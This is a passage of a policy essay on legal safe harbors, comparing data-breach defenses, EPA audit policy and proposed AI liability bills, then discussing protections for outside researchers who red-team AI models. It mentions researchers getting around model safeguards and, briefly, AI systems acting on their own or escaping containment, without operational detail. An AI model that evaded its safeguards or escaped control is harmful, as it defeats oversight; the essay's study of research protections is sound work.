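Since November 2018, Ohio has offered a defense to companies sued over a data breach. To qualify, a company must write, maintain and follow a security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Ohio accepts the payment card industry's standard only in combination with another framework. The defense covers claims that poor security caused the breach, but not claims that the company broke a contract.

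Ohio's defense rewards a company for having a security program rather than for finding weaknesses. The company doesn't have to show that it looked for the weakness the thieves used, though some of the frameworks call for penetration tests. It knows what the law expects, but a jury still has to decide whether it followed its own program. The risk is that the company will work harder on the documents the defense requires than on a weakness that no framework mentions.

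Connecticut adopted a smaller reward in 2021, under which a company with a qualifying program avoids punitive damages after a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. These laws resemble the last rule in the table because the injured person can still claim compensation. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of them reduced breaches or made companies test more.

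There is better evidence from pollution law. Since 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that discover their own violations. To get the full reduction under the current version of its audit policy, a company must find the problem through a systematic audit or compliance program, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must tell the agency within 21 days and before an inspector or a plaintiff would have found the problem. It must also correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

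In return, the agency waives the part of the fine meant as punishment. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law, such as the $500,000 a factory saved by not installing a filter. A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit gets a 75 percent reduction in the punitive part instead of a full waiver.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under this policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing reports than illegal emissions. The companies may have had few serious violations to find, or may have fixed the serious ones without disclosing them. Either way, a count of disclosures would overstate how well the policy brought out the worst problems. An AI regulator that offered relief for reported failures might similarly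 receive many reports of minor failures, such as rude answers, and none of serious ones, such as the all-night conversation.

Short and Toffel (2008) found that factories were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if their state gave immunity for disclosed violations. In 2011 they found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The researchers couldn't assign companies to disclose at random, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to clean up. The findings still suggest that a safe harbor works best when somebody might otherwise catch the company.

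That is discouraging for AI, where few officials have the access or skill to find a hidden fault. A developer that expects nobody to look gains little from a reduced penalty for reporting one. Victims' lawyers are a more realistic threat, but an agency's promise to reduce its fines doesn't stop them from suing.

Many states also passed audit laws, starting with Oregon in 1993. Some let companies keep audit reports confidential, much like the proposed privilege for self-testing, while others reduced or removed penalties. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that factories audited themselves more in states with these laws. The survey and Short and Toffel's result on immunity measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A law may persuade a company to disclose what its existing audits find without persuading it to audit more.

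Texas passed one of the broader audit laws in 1995. It gave a company immunity only if the company disclosed the violation promptly, started correcting it and finished within a reasonable time. The state's 2025 AI defense includes none of these conditions.

### Relief for developers who publish plans or accept outside review

The most generous proposal so far for frontier developers is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which OpenAI backed. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through something the model did on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it before release and publish a summary of its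 test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

| Scheme | Must the company find the problem? | Must it test to a set standard? | Must it fix the problem? | Must it report? | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI defense | Yes | No | No | No | No liability in the attorney general's suit |
| Colorado's 2024 defense (never in force) | Yes | Yes, and follow a risk framework | Yes | Not for the defense itself | A defense in the attorney general's suit |
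| EPA audit policy | Yes | A systematic audit, for full relief | Yes, usually in 60 days | Yes, in 21 days | No punitive part of the fine |
| Ohio breach defense | No | A recognized security framework | Not a particular weakness | Not for the defense itself | A defense to injury-type claims by victims |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | No | Only its own published plan | Only what its plan promises | A public summary | No liability for critical harms unless intentional or reckless |

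The Illinois plan would need only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures, and the developer could redact proprietary information. The developer would have to disclose whether it used outside testers, but wouldn't have to use any. It could skip the new plan and report if it expected no material difference in risk between its new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar plan could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Those routes would bring in some outside scrutiny, but they are optional.

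The exception for recklessness matters most to a red team, because victims' best way to overcome the developer's legal protection would be to show that executives ignored a red team's finding. A developer that followed a vague plan and never found the danger would keep its protection. The bill would therefore reward developers for publishing a plan, but make thorough testing legally riskier than superficial testing.

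The bill's thresholds would also produce strange results. A developer might owe compensation if its model caused 99 deaths through one of the listed dangers, but nothing if it caused 100. The bill doesn't limit critical harm to a single incident, so a developer might argue that deaths from separate incidents count together toward the 100.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI told Wired the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. A supporter could add that lawsuits do little to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. That argument is weaker near the bill's $1 billion threshold, since the largest developers could afford to pay that much.

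Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil, who has argued elsewhere for strict liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement.

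The bill stalled on May 22, 2026, when the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By July, Illinois had enacted another law on frontier models, which relies on audits and fines. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must explain each departure from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The law's core duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

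According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with fines of up to $3 million for later violations. But a family suing for negligence could still quote a published audit's criticisms to a jury. Publishing may therefore help plaintiffs, whereas under SB 3444 it would have protected a developer from some lawsuits.

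Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers an advantage in lawsuits over injury or property damage. One version would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Supporters hoped that expert bodies would update their standards faster than a legislature could, and that legal protection would attract developers to a voluntary scheme. Ball's framework for private certification proposes a similar exchange of legal protection for voluntary certification.

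A presumption is safer for the public than immunity, because a family with the tester's report could still win in court. But developers would choose the certifier. If several certifiers compete for their business, the one with the easiest test could sell the same legal advantage as the one with the hardest, as happened with automated scans of online shops. To address this, SB 813 would have let the state revoke a certifier's license, but an official would first have had to notice that its tests were weak. The bill did not pass in 2025.

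The federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which Politico published in October 2026, would require outside review. In the published accounts, it offers no relief from suits for damages, but it would protect developers in other ways. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

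Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule would bar payment for a favorable result, but it wouldn't remove the hope of repeat business, which distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI similarly expects that, without licensing or standards, evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

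An evaluator's finding would also carry limited weight in court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the evaluator or the government, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment, but is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress that would set standards for evaluators.

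TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing the draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that by circulating a draft, a company signals which compromises it would accept. Cimino has since promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

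Other reformers want to keep liability as a backstop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a plan in which a government body would test each model before release but could not stop the launch. The paper favors liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor". Such liability seems the better default for catastrophic risks, at least until a regulator can judge whether a developer's testing deserves credit.

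### Protection for outside researchers

The protections described so far apply to companies. If an independent researcher attacks a model without an invitation, the company that owns it can close her account or sue her.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, described how leading AI companies' terms of service discouraged research. The terms banned users from getting around safeguards or producing harmful content, which red teamers have to try to do. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other protected work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

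Researchers also feared two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI had already argued that the New York Times was hacking when it probed ChatGPT for its copyright suit. The legal danger may have been smaller than researchers feared. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information on a computer doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by looking at it for an improper reason. But a graduate student may still drop a project to avoid paying for legal advice.

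Longpre and colleagues reported that these fears also affected what people tested. Some researchers chose milder attacks or shared serious findings only with friends. Others avoided the risk of losing their accounts by testing models they could download and run themselves, although many more people used the closed products. Longpre and colleagues based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the risks had deterred altogether. The evidence shows that the problem existed but not how much research it prevented.

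"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tested its system in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would give them a transparent way to appeal if it did. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

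These conditions are closer to the EPA's than to Texas's, because researchers would have to report what they found. Only the company could make the repair, and the proposal couldn't force it to. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into another person's account. Some companies also reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought removing that discretion was the most important condition. A company embarrassed by a finding should not judge whether the person who made it deserves protection.

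Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. A legal safe harbor handles this risk fairly well, because anyone who hurt users or kept a flaw secret to exploit it would fail the conditions. Protecting researchers from account suspensions is harder, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they will do with an answer about nerve agents. The proposal would let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or let researchers appeal suspensions afterwards. Vouching is faster for people at well-known institutions but less helpful to an artist working alone.

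OpenAI extended its policy to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the policy's limits unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbor for good-faith AI research that its customers could adopt. Outsiders still need an invitation to get the deepest access, such as METR's desks at Anthropic.

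American lawmakers have done less. The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it doesn't clearly cover tests for bias or bad advice. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on harmful AI outputs from section 1201. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption could not change. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect outsiders who find them.

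The EU has gone further in its Code of Practice. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Evaluators whom the developer has already accepted benefit most from this promise.

Companies have a legal reason to be wary of outside researchers. A researcher who emails a company about a fault puts it on notice and has a copy of the email, while an employee's report may stay in the company's files until a lawsuit. In Texas, the researcher's email might also give the company a defense against the attorney general, because the law counts outside feedback as a way of discovering a violation. That law does not protect the researcher if the company closes her account.
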